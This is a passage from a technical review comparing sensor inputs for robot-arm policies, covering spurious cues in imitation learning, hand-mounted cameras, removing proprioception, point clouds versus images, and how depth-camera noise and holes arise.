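The most direct test of the argument is to add or remove one of a policy's inputs and keep everything else the same. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a well-known thought experiment of this kind. A network learns to drive by copying a human driver, and its camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict most of the driver's braking from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives the car itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network has no cue to start braking. A network trained with the dashboard masked out has to use the road ahead, including any pedestrians on it, and it drives well.

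The distribution shifts in this example because the policy has replaced the human driver, so the light now depends on the policy's own earlier actions. The road and the camera are unchanged. Any imitation policy faces this kind of shift, even in the place where it was trained.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the policy's input, which in the games meant drawing a small number on the screen. A policy can easily come to rely on the previous action because experts often repeat what they have just done. The policies with and without this input had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations. Those without it approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while the others needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did.

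Wang and colleagues ran an earlier, more realistic driving experiment, and de Haan and colleagues reproduce its results. The policies used overhead images to drive in a near-photorealistic video game, and one version also received the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
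| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The version that also saw past positions predicted the expert's actions better but drove about half as far and collided nearly twice as often. The collision comparison is the least certain because the counts varied a lot (±5.72 with past positions and ±2.55 without). A developer choosing sensors by comparing the two versions on unseen demonstrations would have picked the one that drove worse, because the spurious correlation is just as strong in those demonstrations as in the training data.

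To find out which inputs to remove, de Haan and colleagues train one network with random subsets of its inputs masked. They then run it with different masks and compare the rewards, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the masked versions disagree. Chen and colleagues adapted this method to their two-armed robot. Both rely on information that recorded demonstrations don't contain, such as the results of running the policy.

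### A camera on the robot's hand

A designer can also hide part of the scene by moving the camera. *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands* (Hsu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared a camera mounted on the arm's hand with a fixed one that viewed the whole workspace. The experiment tests the u/v argument with a geometric factor, but it doesn't directly test depth sensing because both were colour cameras. If the table, object and gripper all rise by 5 cm, the hand camera's image of the table and object stays the same, while the fixed camera's image changes.

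Hsu and colleagues trained two policies to pick up a sponge with a physical robot, one for each camera, using the same 360 demonstrations. Both policies also received the gripper's position and how far open it was. The table shows their success rates over 20 trials per condition. The rows for new objects and new surfaces average three conditions each.

| Change from training | Hand camera | Fixed camera |
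|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Table 5 cm lower | 50% | 10% |
| Table 2.5 cm lower | 80% | 60% |
| Table 2.5 cm higher | 85% | 35% |
| Table 5 cm higher | 65% | 0% |
| New distracting objects | 52% | 23% |
| New patterns on the table surface | 28% | 8% |

The two policies performed equally well under the training conditions, so their differences elsewhere are differences in robustness. The hand camera's advantage was largest when the table's height changed, as expected from the argument. The hand-camera policy did worst with new surface patterns, which makes sense because a colour camera on the hand still records the table's pattern. Its success rate also fell when the table was 5 cm higher or lower. The image alone does not explain this drop, but the policy also received the gripper's position relative to the robot's base, which had changed.

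The advantage also appeared in simulation with other training methods. In a cube-grasping task, policies trained by imitation averaged 92% success under the changed conditions with the hand camera and 64% with the fixed one. Policies trained by reinforcement learning averaged 95% and 47%.

However, a hand camera can leave out too much. Hsu and colleagues tested policies on six more simulated tasks, with objects placed outside the range of positions used in training. In two of the tasks, the target started to the left or right of the gripper, out of the hand camera's view. A policy with only that camera initially had no information about which way to move, and it did worse than one with only the fixed camera, both in training and in the tests.

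Adding the fixed camera solved this but worsened performance on other tasks. In pressing a button and in the easier of two peg-insertion tasks, policies with both cameras did significantly worse in the tests than policies with only the hand camera, and in two more tasks they did slightly worse. Averaged over all six tasks, success was 70% with the hand camera, 56% with the fixed camera and 67% with both.

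Hsu and colleagues then limited the information the policy could take from the fixed camera. Their method, a variational information bottleneck, adds noise to the encoder's output and penalises the encoder for letting through more information about the image. Average success with both cameras rose to 84%. Applying the bottleneck to both cameras lowered it to 52%, so the benefit depended on restricting only the fixed camera.

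Hsu and colleagues conclude that the fixed view is necessary in tasks where the hand view isn't sufficient, but that it also harms generalisation. The evidence for harm in those tasks is indirect. Adding the fixed camera raised test success far above what either camera achieved alone, and the bottleneck raised it further, which suggests that the unrestricted view had still allowed some overfitting. They also tuned the strength of the bottleneck on examples from the test conditions, which a designer can't do without knowing what will change.

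### Policies without proprioception

Proprioception might look like the safest input of all, because lighting and paint don't affect it. But Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, found that it can cause complete failure when the height of the table changes. They fine-tuned π0 to pick up a pen and put it in a holder, with the table always at 80 cm. They then tested it at 72 cm and 90 cm. The policies received images from an overhead camera and from one or two cameras on the wrist. The table gives the number of successes in 30 trials:

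| Policy | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With proprioception | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| With proprioception, height reading corrected by hand | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| With proprioception, random noise of up to 5 cm added to the height | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Without proprioception, ordinary wrist camera | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Without proprioception, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

In the second row, Zhao and colleagues shifted the height reading by the difference in table height to match the readings from training. That change alone took the policy from no successes to 60 out of 60. The images still showed the table at its new height, so the proprioceptive input must have caused the failure.

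Grasping the pen depends on the gripper's height above the table, but proprioception gives its height relative to the robot. When the table is always at 80 cm, the two heights differ by a constant, so a policy can learn to close the gripper at a certain reading regardless of where the pen is. Varying the table height in the training data did little to help. Zhao and colleagues collected 30 demonstrations at each centimetre of table height from 75 to 84 cm, but the policy with proprioception still succeeded in only 12% of trials at 72 and 90 cm.

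In three pick-and-place tasks, removing proprioception raised average success from 0% to 85% when the height changed. Across those tasks and two harder ones, folding a shirt and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator, it raised average success from 6% to 64% when objects or arms moved sideways. Under the training conditions, the policies did about equally well with and without proprioception. The improvement also appeared with two other policy designs.

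The policies could do without proprioception only because they output the gripper's displacement. Moving 2 cm down, for example, is right whenever the gripper is 2 cm above the pen. When Zhao and colleagues had the policy without proprioception output changes in joint angles instead, it never succeeded at a new height or with the pen holder in a new place. The same change in a joint's angle moves the gripper differently depending on the arm's current pose, which images from the wrist don't show.

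The cameras also had to cover enough of the scene. At the new heights, the policy succeeded in 22% of trials with the overhead camera as its only input, and in 98% when it also had two wide-angle wrist cameras. Removing the overhead camera then made it more robust still. At a table height of 100 cm, it succeeded in every trial without the overhead camera and in none with it. When Zhao and colleagues moved the pen holder 20 cm, it succeeded in 80% of trials without that camera and in none with it. This agrees with the results for hand cameras, where a view of the whole workspace helped only when the hand view was insufficient.

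A policy with proprioception can still succeed when the table moves. The hand-camera policy of Hsu and colleagues received the gripper's position and succeeded in 50% to 85% of trials with the table up to 5 cm higher or lower. These height changes were smaller than those in the pen task, where the policy with proprioception failed completely. The demonstrations also began with the gripper in varied positions, which may have made its position a less reliable cue.

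Removing proprioception may also have a drawback. Zhao and colleagues note that policies without it might be sensitive to the background, so moving the robot and table to a new place may require more fine-tuning. If so, removing proprioception could trade failures under a geometric shift for failures under an appearance shift. Zhao and colleagues don't report how policies with proprioception handle the same change of background. Those policies also use cameras and might do just as badly, so we can't tell whether removing proprioception causes the problem.

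### Keeping the channel and weakening the cue

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) object to work such as that of Zhao and colleagues on the grounds that removing an input solves a problem in one task but may create problems in others. A channel that supplies a spurious cue in one task may carry necessary information in another, and a general-purpose robot has to do both tasks. Gerigk and colleagues propose keeping the channel and changing the training so that the policy depends less on the cue.

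Task scrubbing adds a small classifier to identify the task from the policy's visual features. Training improves the classifier, but it also adjusts the visual part of the policy to make the classifier fail, a step called gradient reversal. The visual features that identify the task therefore keep shifting during training while the instruction remains stable, so the action part of the network comes to depend more on the instruction.

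Gerigk and colleagues tested this in the LIBERO setting that Xing and colleagues had used, where each of two tasks had its own camera viewpoint in training. A trial counted as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position. These are average results over three training runs, before and after adding task scrubbing, with the largest difference in viewpoint:

| Model | Success, crossed pairs | Shortcuts, crossed pairs | Success, training pairs |
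|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Before scrubbing, π0 took the shortcut almost every time and SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, although all four models trained on the same demonstrations. When Gerigk and colleagues gave SmolVLA's design a different pretrained vision-language model, the shortcuts usually increased. A correlation in the data makes a shortcut possible, but whether a policy takes it also depends on the network and its pretraining. This complicates comparisons of sensors, since a sensor's advantage with π0 might not appear with SmolVLA. Avoiding shortcuts also did not make SmolVLA reliable, since it succeeded in only 10% of the crossed trials.

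Task scrubbing also worked on a physical robot that had to place a cup to the left or right. In training, left placements always had a purple cup and a blue towel in the background, while right placements had a green cup and no towel. One version of SmolVLA took the shortcut in every trial that broke these pairings before scrubbing, and succeeded in all of them afterwards. This result comes from a single training run and 20 trials for each combination.

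A depth camera would have hidden the colour of the cups, but it would also have hidden colour in every other task, which is the kind of loss Gerigk and colleagues have in mind. Modality dropout, covered in a later section, is another way to reduce an agent's dependence on a sensor without removing it. It works by hiding a sensor at random during training.

Gerigk and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, penalising the policy for using the image when it chooses an action. This helped the SmolVLA models, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed trials.

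Task scrubbing requires task labels, and every test involved only two tasks at a time. For π0.5, the model from one of the three training runs still took the shortcut in about 90% of crossed trials, and average success under the training conditions fell by 21 points. Gerigk and colleagues also chose the scrubbing strength partly by its success on crossed combinations, so the tuning used information about the change the method would later face.

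Scrubbing also leaves the cue in the network. After training, Gerigk and colleagues could still identify the task from the visual features with a simple classifier. The policy has only learned not to use the cue, whereas a sensor that never records the cue guarantees that the policy can't use it. The advantage of scrubbing is that the colour of the cup remains available for tasks that need it.

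## Do point clouds make robot arms more robust than images do?

Point clouds can make a robot arm much less sensitive to a moved camera, provided the software knows the camera's new position. This benefit depends heavily on the encoder, and coloured point clouds can fail under new lighting as badly as colour images do. In a comparison from September 2026, the policy that coped best with varied camera positions used ordinary images with a 3D position attached to each part of the image, rather than a point cloud.

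### Three ways to encode the same depth readings

A network can take depth readings as a depth map, a point cloud or a pointmap. A pointmap has the same pixel grid as a depth map, but each pixel holds the three coordinates its point would have in a point cloud.

In the earlier mug example, sliding the camera moved the rim from column 440 to column 590. The rim's entry moves 150 columns in both a depth map and a pointmap. If the camera is correctly calibrated, though, the pointmap entry still contains the same three coordinates in the robot's frame, and the point cloud entry doesn't change at all because a cloud has no columns. A policy that uses the depth map must learn to treat the two columns alike, and it can't learn that from demonstrations recorded by a single fixed camera.

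The encodings also differ in which readings the network combines. A convolutional network merges adjacent pixels, so at the edge of the mug it mixes the rim with a wall that may be two metres behind it. In *Point Cloud Models Improve Visual Robustness in Robotic Learners*, Peri, Lee and colleagues (2024) suspect that this mixing is why RGB-D policies cope badly with visual changes. A network for point clouds can instead group points by how close they are in space.

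Moving the camera still changes how densely the cloud samples each surface. On a surface facing the camera, points from neighbouring pixels are z/f apart, which is 0.80/600 m or 1.3 mm for the mug. At twice the distance the gap doubles, so the same patch yields a quarter as many points. Calibration matters for the camera's angle as well as its position. If someone turns the camera by 5° without updating the calibration, the computed position of a point 0.80 m away shifts by about 0.80 × tan 5°, or 7 cm.

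### The OBSBench comparison

Zhu and colleagues built OBSBench, a set of 125 simulated tasks for robot arms, to compare inputs. They ran their experiments on 19 of the tasks, ten from the simulator ManiSkill2 and nine from RLBench. For each input, they trained policies from scratch on the same demonstrations, with the same training settings and without data augmentation (random changes to the training inputs). All policies used one front camera. The point clouds included colour unless stated otherwise.

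They also used two types of policy, both predicting short sequences of actions. ACT does this with a transformer, while Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into actions. The image encoders were ResNet (a convolutional network), ViT (a transformer that splits the image into patches) and MultiViT (a version of ViT that takes in colour and depth separately). For point clouds, SpUNet applies convolutions to the occupied cells of a 3D grid, while PointNet processes each point separately with the same small network. PointNet has 0.14 million parameters, compared with 23.5 million for ResNet.

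These are the average success rates on all 19 tasks. The Diffusion Policy column averages the published scores for the individual tasks.

| Input | Encoder | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | ResNet | 32% | 13% |
| RGB | ViT | 23% | 8% |
| RGB-D | ResNet | 34% | 23% |
| RGB-D | ViT | 15% | 13% |
| RGB-D | MultiViT | 18% | 6% |
| Point cloud | SpUNet | 37% | 20% |
| Point cloud | PointNet | 39% | 23% |

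With ACT, both cloud encoders did better than every image encoder, but the gap between SpUNet and the RGB-D ResNet is only three points. Results on individual tasks vary much more. SpUNet took meat off a grill in 72% of trials, against 36% for the best image policy. The RGB-D ResNet put money in a safe in 84% of trials, against 60% for the better cloud policy. PointNet never turned a faucet, while the RGB ResNet did in 49% of trials.

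Zhu and colleagues report that with Diffusion Policy, PointNet beat the best other kind of input by 77%. That figure matches a comparison of PointNet's 23% average with the RGB ResNet's 13%, but the RGB-D ResNet also averaged 23%. PointNet may still have a small lead, because its Diffusion Policy scores on the ManiSkill2 tasks are identical to those listed elsewhere in the paper for clouds without colour. With colour, it averaged 45% on those ten tasks, against 40% for the RGB-D ResNet.

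Zhu and colleagues also ran 20 trials per task with real arms, using ACT and two depth cameras. Average success across three tasks was 67% with point clouds, 43% with RGB and 33% with RGB-D. The trials took place in the training environment, so they did not test how robust each input was to changed conditions.

### Why depth maps did so badly

Depth alone was the best input for navigation in Habitat, but it was one of the worst here. Zhu and colleagues could test it only on the ManiSkill2 tasks, because the RLBench tasks vary in colour. These are average success rates on the ten ManiSkill2 tasks:

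| Input | Encoder | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth map | ResNet | 21% | 13% |
| Point cloud without colour | SpUNet | 27% | 30% |
| Point cloud without colour | PointNet | 38% | 37% |
| RGB | ResNet | 41% | 20% |
| RGB-D | ResNet | 32% | 40% |
| Pointmap with colour | ResNet | 43% | 28% |
| Point cloud with colour | PointNet | 45% | 45% |

The first three rows use the same depth readings, yet PointNet with a colourless cloud did far better than ResNet with a depth map. Zhu and colleagues suggest that depth values vary too much as objects move nearer or farther, and that large background areas have very different values from the small objects that matter. Depth maps might have worked so much better in Habitat because a navigating robot mostly needs to find large open spaces, whereas a task like stacking cubes depends on small differences in depth.

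It's less clear that coordinates are better than depth when both stay in an image. With ACT, adding depth as a fourth channel lowered ResNet's success from 41% to 32%, while adding coordinates raised it to 43%. With Diffusion Policy, the RGB-D version did better than the pointmap. (A summary table in the same paper lists only 3% for that RGB-D policy, which doesn't match its scores on the individual tasks.)

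### Moving the camera by 5 or 10 degrees

Zhu and colleagues then moved the camera by 5° or 10°, vertically or horizontally, without retraining the policies. The next table compares the average score across these four changes with the original scores on the same 19 tasks. The baseline is the ACT scores because the camera test's individual results match that policy.

| Input | Encoder | Original camera | Moved camera | Share of success kept |
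|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | ResNet | 32% | 18% | 56% |
| RGB | ViT | 23% | 9% | 39% |
| RGB-D | MultiViT | 18% | 10% | 56% |
| Point cloud | SpUNet | 37% | 21% | 57% |
| Point cloud | PointNet | 39% | 40% | 103% |

PointNet and SpUNet received the same kind of point cloud, but PointNet lost little or none of its success, while SpUNet lost almost as large a share as the RGB ResNet did. When the task was to sweep dirt into a dustpan, moving the camera 10° horizontally cut success from 90% to 8% for SpUNet, from 72% to 0% for the RGB ResNet, and from 100% to 96% for PointNet.

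Zhu and colleagues conclude that point clouds are notably resilient to camera moves. The original scores support this for PointNet but not for SpUNet. Pretraining didn't give SpUNet an advantage over a pretrained RGB-D model either. PonderV2, a pretrained SpUNet, and MultiMAE, a pretrained MultiViT that uses RGB-D images, both kept 58% of their success when the camera moved.

One possible reason is that PointNet processes each point on its own, while SpUNet combines neighbouring points in layer after layer, so a camera move that hides or reveals part of a surface may change more of SpUNet's features. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest that point-based networks emphasise global information, which could help under geometric changes. The simulator gave every cloud exact coordinates after the camera moved, so PointNet was tested only with perfect calibration.

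### Lighting, noise and background colour

Zhu and colleagues tested appearance shifts on a single task, stacking a red cube on a green one. They changed the light to six other intensities, from a tenth of the original to ten times as bright. To add noise, they switched to a ray-tracing renderer and turned off its noise filter. They changed the grey floor to shades of red or green. The table shows the range of success rates in each test, with 400 trials per condition.

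| Input | Encoder | Unchanged | Lighting | Noise | Floor colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | ResNet | 32% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| RGB-D | MultiMAE (pretrained) | 30% | 4–22% | 20–23% | 0–11% |
| Point cloud | SpUNet | 22% | 1–21% | 9–12% | 21–22% |
| Point cloud | PonderV2 (pretrained) | 35% | 0–25% | 14–16% | 33–37% |
| Point cloud | PointNet | 35% | 0% | 0% | 35–37% |

PointNet, the most robust encoder when the camera moved, failed completely in the lighting and noise tests. The light in the simulator doesn't affect the points' coordinates, so the failure must come from the colours attached to them. Removing the colours wouldn't have helped. When trained without colour, PointNet with ACT succeeded in only 1% of trials on this task, presumably because it couldn't identify which cube to pick up. The cubes' colours are part of u here, and the policy has to recognise them under different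 lights.

Changing the floor colour barely affected the point cloud policies but made the RGB ResNet fail completely. The floor may be easy to ignore in a point cloud because its points are at a different height from the cubes. An RGB policy has no height coordinate to separate the two.

In the noise test, the new renderer's colours and shadows may have lowered scores more than the noise did. Zhu and colleagues varied the noise by tracing between 2 and 64 rays per pixel, but the scores hardly changed.

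### Separating the encoder from the input

Point clouds and images normally go through different encoders, so it is hard to attribute a difference in success to the input alone. Zhu and colleagues therefore also fed images to PointNet and SpUNet, treating each pixel as a point with its position in the image as its coordinates. On the ManiSkill2 tasks, PointNet with ACT succeeded in 39% of trials with RGB images and 45% with point clouds. SpUNet with ACT succeeded in 35% and 41%, respectively. With Diffusion Policy, the success rate was higher with point clouds by 7 percentage points for PointNet and 2 for SpUNet.

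Design choices within the point cloud encoders had larger effects. Most systems thin the cloud before encoding it to save computation. With ACT, thinning it after encoding raised PointNet's success rate from 31% to 45% and SpUNet's from 21% to 41%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to local detail that early thinning discards.

These tests used the training conditions, so they don't isolate how the input affects robustness. In the tests that changed the conditions, the results for PointNet and SpUNet often differed more from each other than from the results for images.

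### Reinforcement learning with coloured clouds

Peri and colleagues found a more consistent advantage for point clouds in policies trained with reinforcement learning. Their main method trains a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, and trains the policy on its predictions. One version used coloured point clouds, encoded with PointConv, which combines features from nearby points. The other used RGB-D images, which add depth as a fourth channel. Training used a single camera position, field of view and lighting condition.

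In the simplest task, lifting a cube, both versions learned well, which makes their losses comparable. These are the average rewards:

| Condition | Point cloud | RGB-D |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 325 | 305 |
| New viewpoints | 280 (−14%) | 73 (−76%) |
| New fields of view | 257 (−21%) | 112 (−63%) |
| New lighting | 259 (−20%) | 126 (−59%) |

(The text of the paper gives the cloud policy's loss under new viewpoints as 6%, but the rewards in its table imply 14%.)

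Peri and colleagues looked more closely at a harder task, picking up a red cube from among other cubes. They trained each policy until it succeeded in over 90% of trials, and included versions that learned without a world model. Turning or tilting the camera by more than 0.1 radians (about 6°) reduced the success rate of both RGB-D policies to 0%. The point-cloud policies kept working even after large changes, as long as the arm stayed clearly in view.

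Changing the field of view also cut the RGB-D policies' success rate to 0%, while that of the cloud policies fell only slightly. The formulas from the first section show why. For an image 640 pixels wide, a 90° lens has a focal length of 320 pixels and a 45° lens one of about 773. The rim of the mug, 0.16 m to the right at a depth of 0.80 m, appears 64 pixels from the centre with the 90° lens and 155 pixels with the 45° lens. Multiplying by z/f gives 0.16 m in both cases, so the cloud stays the same if the software knows the focal length.

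The two policies differed in more than the encoding. Peri and colleagues used the camera's known position and focal length to convert every cloud to world coordinates, including after a change, while the RGB-D policy received the image without that correction. They also removed distant points and irrelevant ones, such as the floor, from the clouds. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the advantage came from the cloud format and how much from the calibration and clean-up. Peri and colleagues note that the removal has to be repeated for each new viewpoint, and that the system would probably fail with a moving camera.

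The advantage was smaller for other changes. Dim scenes and a yellow spotlight hurt the RGB-D policies more than the point cloud policies, but the two did about equally well under the other lighting conditions. Adding more distracting objects hurt both, with no significant difference between them. In a separate stacking task, the point cloud policy lost 15% of its reward under new lighting, whereas PointNet failed completely in OBSBench's lighting test on a similar task. Both experiments used coloured point clouds, but they differed in encoder, training method and lighting range, any of which could explain the different results.

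The point-cloud policy also adapted faster when training continued from two new viewpoints. It recovered in 32 and 25 episodes, while the RGB-D policy took 94 and 70. After a change of lighting, both needed about 100. The main drawback of the point-cloud policy was the extra computation, with training taking 2 to 3.5 times as long.

### Images with 3D positions attached

If point clouds help mostly by showing where each visible surface lies relative to the robot, a policy might get the same benefit without one. Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, using a simulated arm opening a cabinet. The arm had a wrist camera and two cameras behind its shoulders. In one setting the shoulder cameras were fixed, and in the other their positions were random in both training and testing.

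All the policies except DP3, a widely used point-cloud policy, shared the same pretrained image encoder, which divides each image into patches. Those policies differed in how they used the depth readings and the cameras' positions. Each score is how far the arm opened the door, as a percentage of how far the expert opened it.

| Policy | Use of depth and camera position | Fixed cameras | Random cameras |
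|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image policy | Neither | 59.1 | 39.5 |
| Plücker raymaps | Camera position only, as the direction of each pixel's ray | 63.6 | 39.5 |
| Canonical views | Both, to redraw the scene from standard viewpoints | 59.1 | 52.8 |
| DP3 | Both, to build a point cloud of the cabinet | 50.9 | 43.9 |
| VGP | Both, to give each image patch a position in the robot's frame | 69.1 | 64.4 |

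VGP, the design that Nakura and colleagues recommend, computes 3D positions for the centre of each image patch, the gripper, and the points that the planned actions would reach. The transformer encodes these positions so that its attention depends on the displacement between them. If a handle is 10 cm in front of the gripper, that displacement stays the same wherever the camera is. The ordinary image policy records only each patch's row and column in the image, and the handle's row and column change when the camera moves.

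With random cameras, the raymap policy, which added camera position but not depth, scored no better than the ordinary one. Three policies combined depth with camera position, using redrawn images, a point cloud or labelled patches, and their scores fell much less when the cameras varied. This supports the idea that robot coordinates matter more than the point cloud format.

DP3's small loss of 7 points probably overstates the robustness of a complete point-cloud system, although Nakura and colleagues interpret it as evidence that point clouds are naturally robust to viewpoint. They gave DP3 the simulator's true mask of the cabinet, so its cloud contained only points on the cabinet, plus four points marking the gripper. A real robot would have to find the cabinet's points itself, usually with a segmentation network that may also fail from a strange angle or in poor light. If the network missed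 the handle or included part of the wall, the policy would receive a cloud unlike any in training. Using the true masks rules out such errors and also removes the background as a source of spurious cues.

DP3's lower overall score doesn't necessarily show a weakness of point clouds either, because DP3 compresses the whole cloud into a single feature vector before choosing actions. When Nakura and colleagues made VGP compress its image features in a similar way, its score with random cameras fell from 64.4 to 35.1. Replacing VGP's pretrained image encoder with a much simpler ResNet lowered the score only to 60.9. The DIPOLE study, covered in a later section, also has weak point-cloud baselines.

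The random cameras in this comparison came from the same range in training and testing. With cameras at higher and more oblique angles than any in training, VGP scored 51.4, canonical views 45.6 and raymaps 29.8. VGP still led, but using positions in the robot's frame didn't prevent a substantial drop in its score. Nakura and colleagues didn't include DP3 in this test.

VGP also depends on calibration. Nakura and colleagues expect real errors of about 1 cm in a camera's position and 1° in its angle, which at a distance of 1 m shifts a point by another 1.7 cm. VGP coped with errors of about this size without having trained on them, but noisier depth readings lowered its score. (The next section covers noisy and missing depth.)

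### Training from more viewpoints

OBSBench and the experiment by Peri and colleagues trained image policies on views from one fixed camera, which may have understated how well images can work. *Beyond Viewpoint Generalization* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that policies using colour images learned more from demonstrations filmed from several angles, even though the test camera stayed in its original position.

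On four simulated tasks, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 12.5% of trials after training from one viewpoint. Adding views from 20° to the left and right raised this to 58.0%, while adding views from 60° raised it only to 19.5%. Some of the gain came from having three times as many videos. Success with the 20° views was 33.5% when Liang and colleagues kept the number of videos and training steps constant by showing each demonstration from only one of the three angles. Ordinary image augmentation, such as cropping or rotating, usually did worse than no augmentation.

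With several viewpoints, the policy depended more on the gripper and the objects and was less sensitive to the background than with one. This fits the earlier argument about spurious cues, because a background feature that predicts the action from one angle may not do so from another. The extra views also helped the pretrained VLA π0, whose average success on 12 tasks rose from 34% to 42%. The test camera stayed fixed, so these results don't show how much the extra views would narrow the gap between images and point clouds after a camera move.

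### A coding error and stronger 3D encoders

Past results may also understate how well point-cloud policies can work. Tests of DP3 found that PointNet did better than larger, newer 3D encoders, so many later systems kept using PointNet. *R3D* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced this result to an error in the widely used Diffusion Policy code.

During training, the code kept a second copy of the network, whose weights were a running average of the original's recent weights, and the robot ran on that copy. Many larger 3D encoders use batch normalisation, which rescales features with an average and a variance stored during training. The code updated the copy's weights but not these stored values, so the robot's network rescaled its features wrongly. PointNet in DP3 was unaffected because it used a different kind of normalisation that doesn't store any values.

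Hong and colleagues tested DP3 on three simulated two-armed tasks before and after correcting the code:

| Encoder | Normalisation | With the error | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Batch | 1.0% | 55.3% |
| Uni3D | Batch | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| PointNet | Layer (stores no averages) | not reported | 57.6% |
| PointSAM | Layer | not reported | 69.3% |

PointSAM's encoder comes from a system for dividing 3D scenes into objects. Its lead of about 12 points over PointNet suggests that point clouds may perform better than they do in comparisons using DP3 with PointNet. OBSBench's Diffusion Policy follows the original implementation, so the error could have affected its results too. The camera and lighting results match the ACT scores, so the error probably doesn't explain why SpUNet lost so much when the camera moved.

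A larger encoder isn't always better, even with correct code. With 1,024 points and 50 demonstrations per task, Hong and colleagues' smallest encoder did best, averaging 83.8% against 73.0% for the largest. With 8,192 points, the smallest fell to 68.0% and the largest rose to 80.2%. A comparison that greatly reduces the number of points may therefore favour small encoders such as PointNet.

Augmentation, which DP3 normally doesn't use, also made a large difference. Hong and colleagues randomly dropped points, added noise to the coordinates and joint readings, changed how they thinned the cloud, and varied the colours' brightness, contrast and saturation. Together, these changes raised average success from 76% to 88% on three easy tasks and from 46% to 66% on three hard ones with many distracting objects. Varying the colours alone raised the hard-task average to 55%. OBSBench used no augmentation,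 so the PointNet policy that failed its lighting test had trained at only one light level.

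## What happens when the depth sensor is imperfect?

Most of the depth readings in the experiments so far came from simulators and contained no errors. Real depth cameras return some wrong distances (noise) and no distance at all for some pixels (holes). Where these errors occur depends partly on how shiny, dark or brightly lit the surfaces are. In simulated tests modelled on a real camera, holes harmed robot-arm policies far more than noise did. When holes appeared, some policies trained on depth without them did worse than policies that had never had a depth sensor.

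### How depth cameras measure distance

A stereo camera takes two images from lenses a short distance apart, and its software finds the same spot in both. A nearby spot shifts more between the images than a distant one. This shift is called the disparity, and it gives the depth:

z = f × B / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses and d is the disparity in pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels and lenses 5 cm apart, the rim of the mug from the first section, 0.80 m away, has a disparity of 600 × 0.05 / 0.80 = 37.5 pixels. If the measured disparity is off by a tenth of a pixel, the depth is wrong by about 2 mm. The same disparity error makes the depth wrong by about 9 mm at 1.60 m and 5 cm at 4 m, because the depth error grows roughly with the square of the distance.

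Stereo matching needs visible texture. On a blank white wall, one spot looks like the next, so the software can't tell which points in the two images correspond. A structured-light camera avoids this problem by projecting a known infrared pattern onto the scene and calculating depth from how the surfaces deform it. Some stereo cameras, including several in the RealSense D series, also project a pattern to give blank surfaces some texture.

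A time-of-flight camera measures how long light takes to reach a surface and return. The depth is half that time multiplied by the speed of light, so a timing error of about 67 picoseconds causes a depth error of 1 cm.

### Glass, mirrors and sunlight

These cameras all need light to come back from the surface in a predictable way. *Commodity RGB-D Sensors* (2019) notes that dark objects absorb the projected pattern, shiny ones reflect it elsewhere and transparent ones bend it. Strong sunlight contains enough infrared to overwhelm the pattern, which is why, according to *Structure-From-Motion and RGBD Depth Fusion* (2021), such cameras often return no useful depth outdoors.

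Time-of-flight cameras have trouble with many of the same materials. In an example from *Polarimetric Pose Prediction* (2021), a semi-transparent vase almost disappeared from the depth map. Shiny cutlery appeared much farther away than it was, because reflections lengthened the light's path.

The same surface can also cause different errors in different cameras. *Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera* (2024) found that on reflective floors, a structured-light camera left large holes in its depth data, while a stereo camera matched the wrong pixels and returned completely wrong distances. Software can recognise a hole as a missing reading, but a wrong distance looks like any other measurement. A single-beam lidar, which measures distance with a laser, was unaffected by the reflective floors.

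Some holes in the depth image come from an object's position rather than its material. *Modelling depth for nonparametric foreground segmentation using RGBD devices* (2016) describes how an object in front can block the camera's light from reaching the background, and how an object can be too close to measure. The camera then returns a special code instead of a distance.

An earlier section showed that no policy can react to a factor that its sensor hides, but real depth cameras don't fully hide colour, shine or lighting. A change in appearance can therefore disturb a policy that uses only depth. In *Manipulation as in Simulation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict from the colour image alone which pixels a particular depth camera would leave empty.

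### Separating noise from holes

Noise and holes normally occur together, so it is hard to tell which one harms a policy. In *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026) measured both on a real camera, then added each separately to perfect simulated depth.

They recorded 706 episodes in which a person operated a robot arm remotely. One stereo camera, a RealSense D405, sat on the arm's wrist, and another, a D435, stood on a fixed mount. To measure noise, they fitted a plane to a small patch of the table and calculated how far the measured points typically lay from it. For the wrist camera, this distance grew from 0.17 mm at a range of 12.5 cm to 2.71 mm at 62.5 cm, and the following formula fits the trend:

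σ(d) = 0.35 × (d / 20 cm)^1.79 mm

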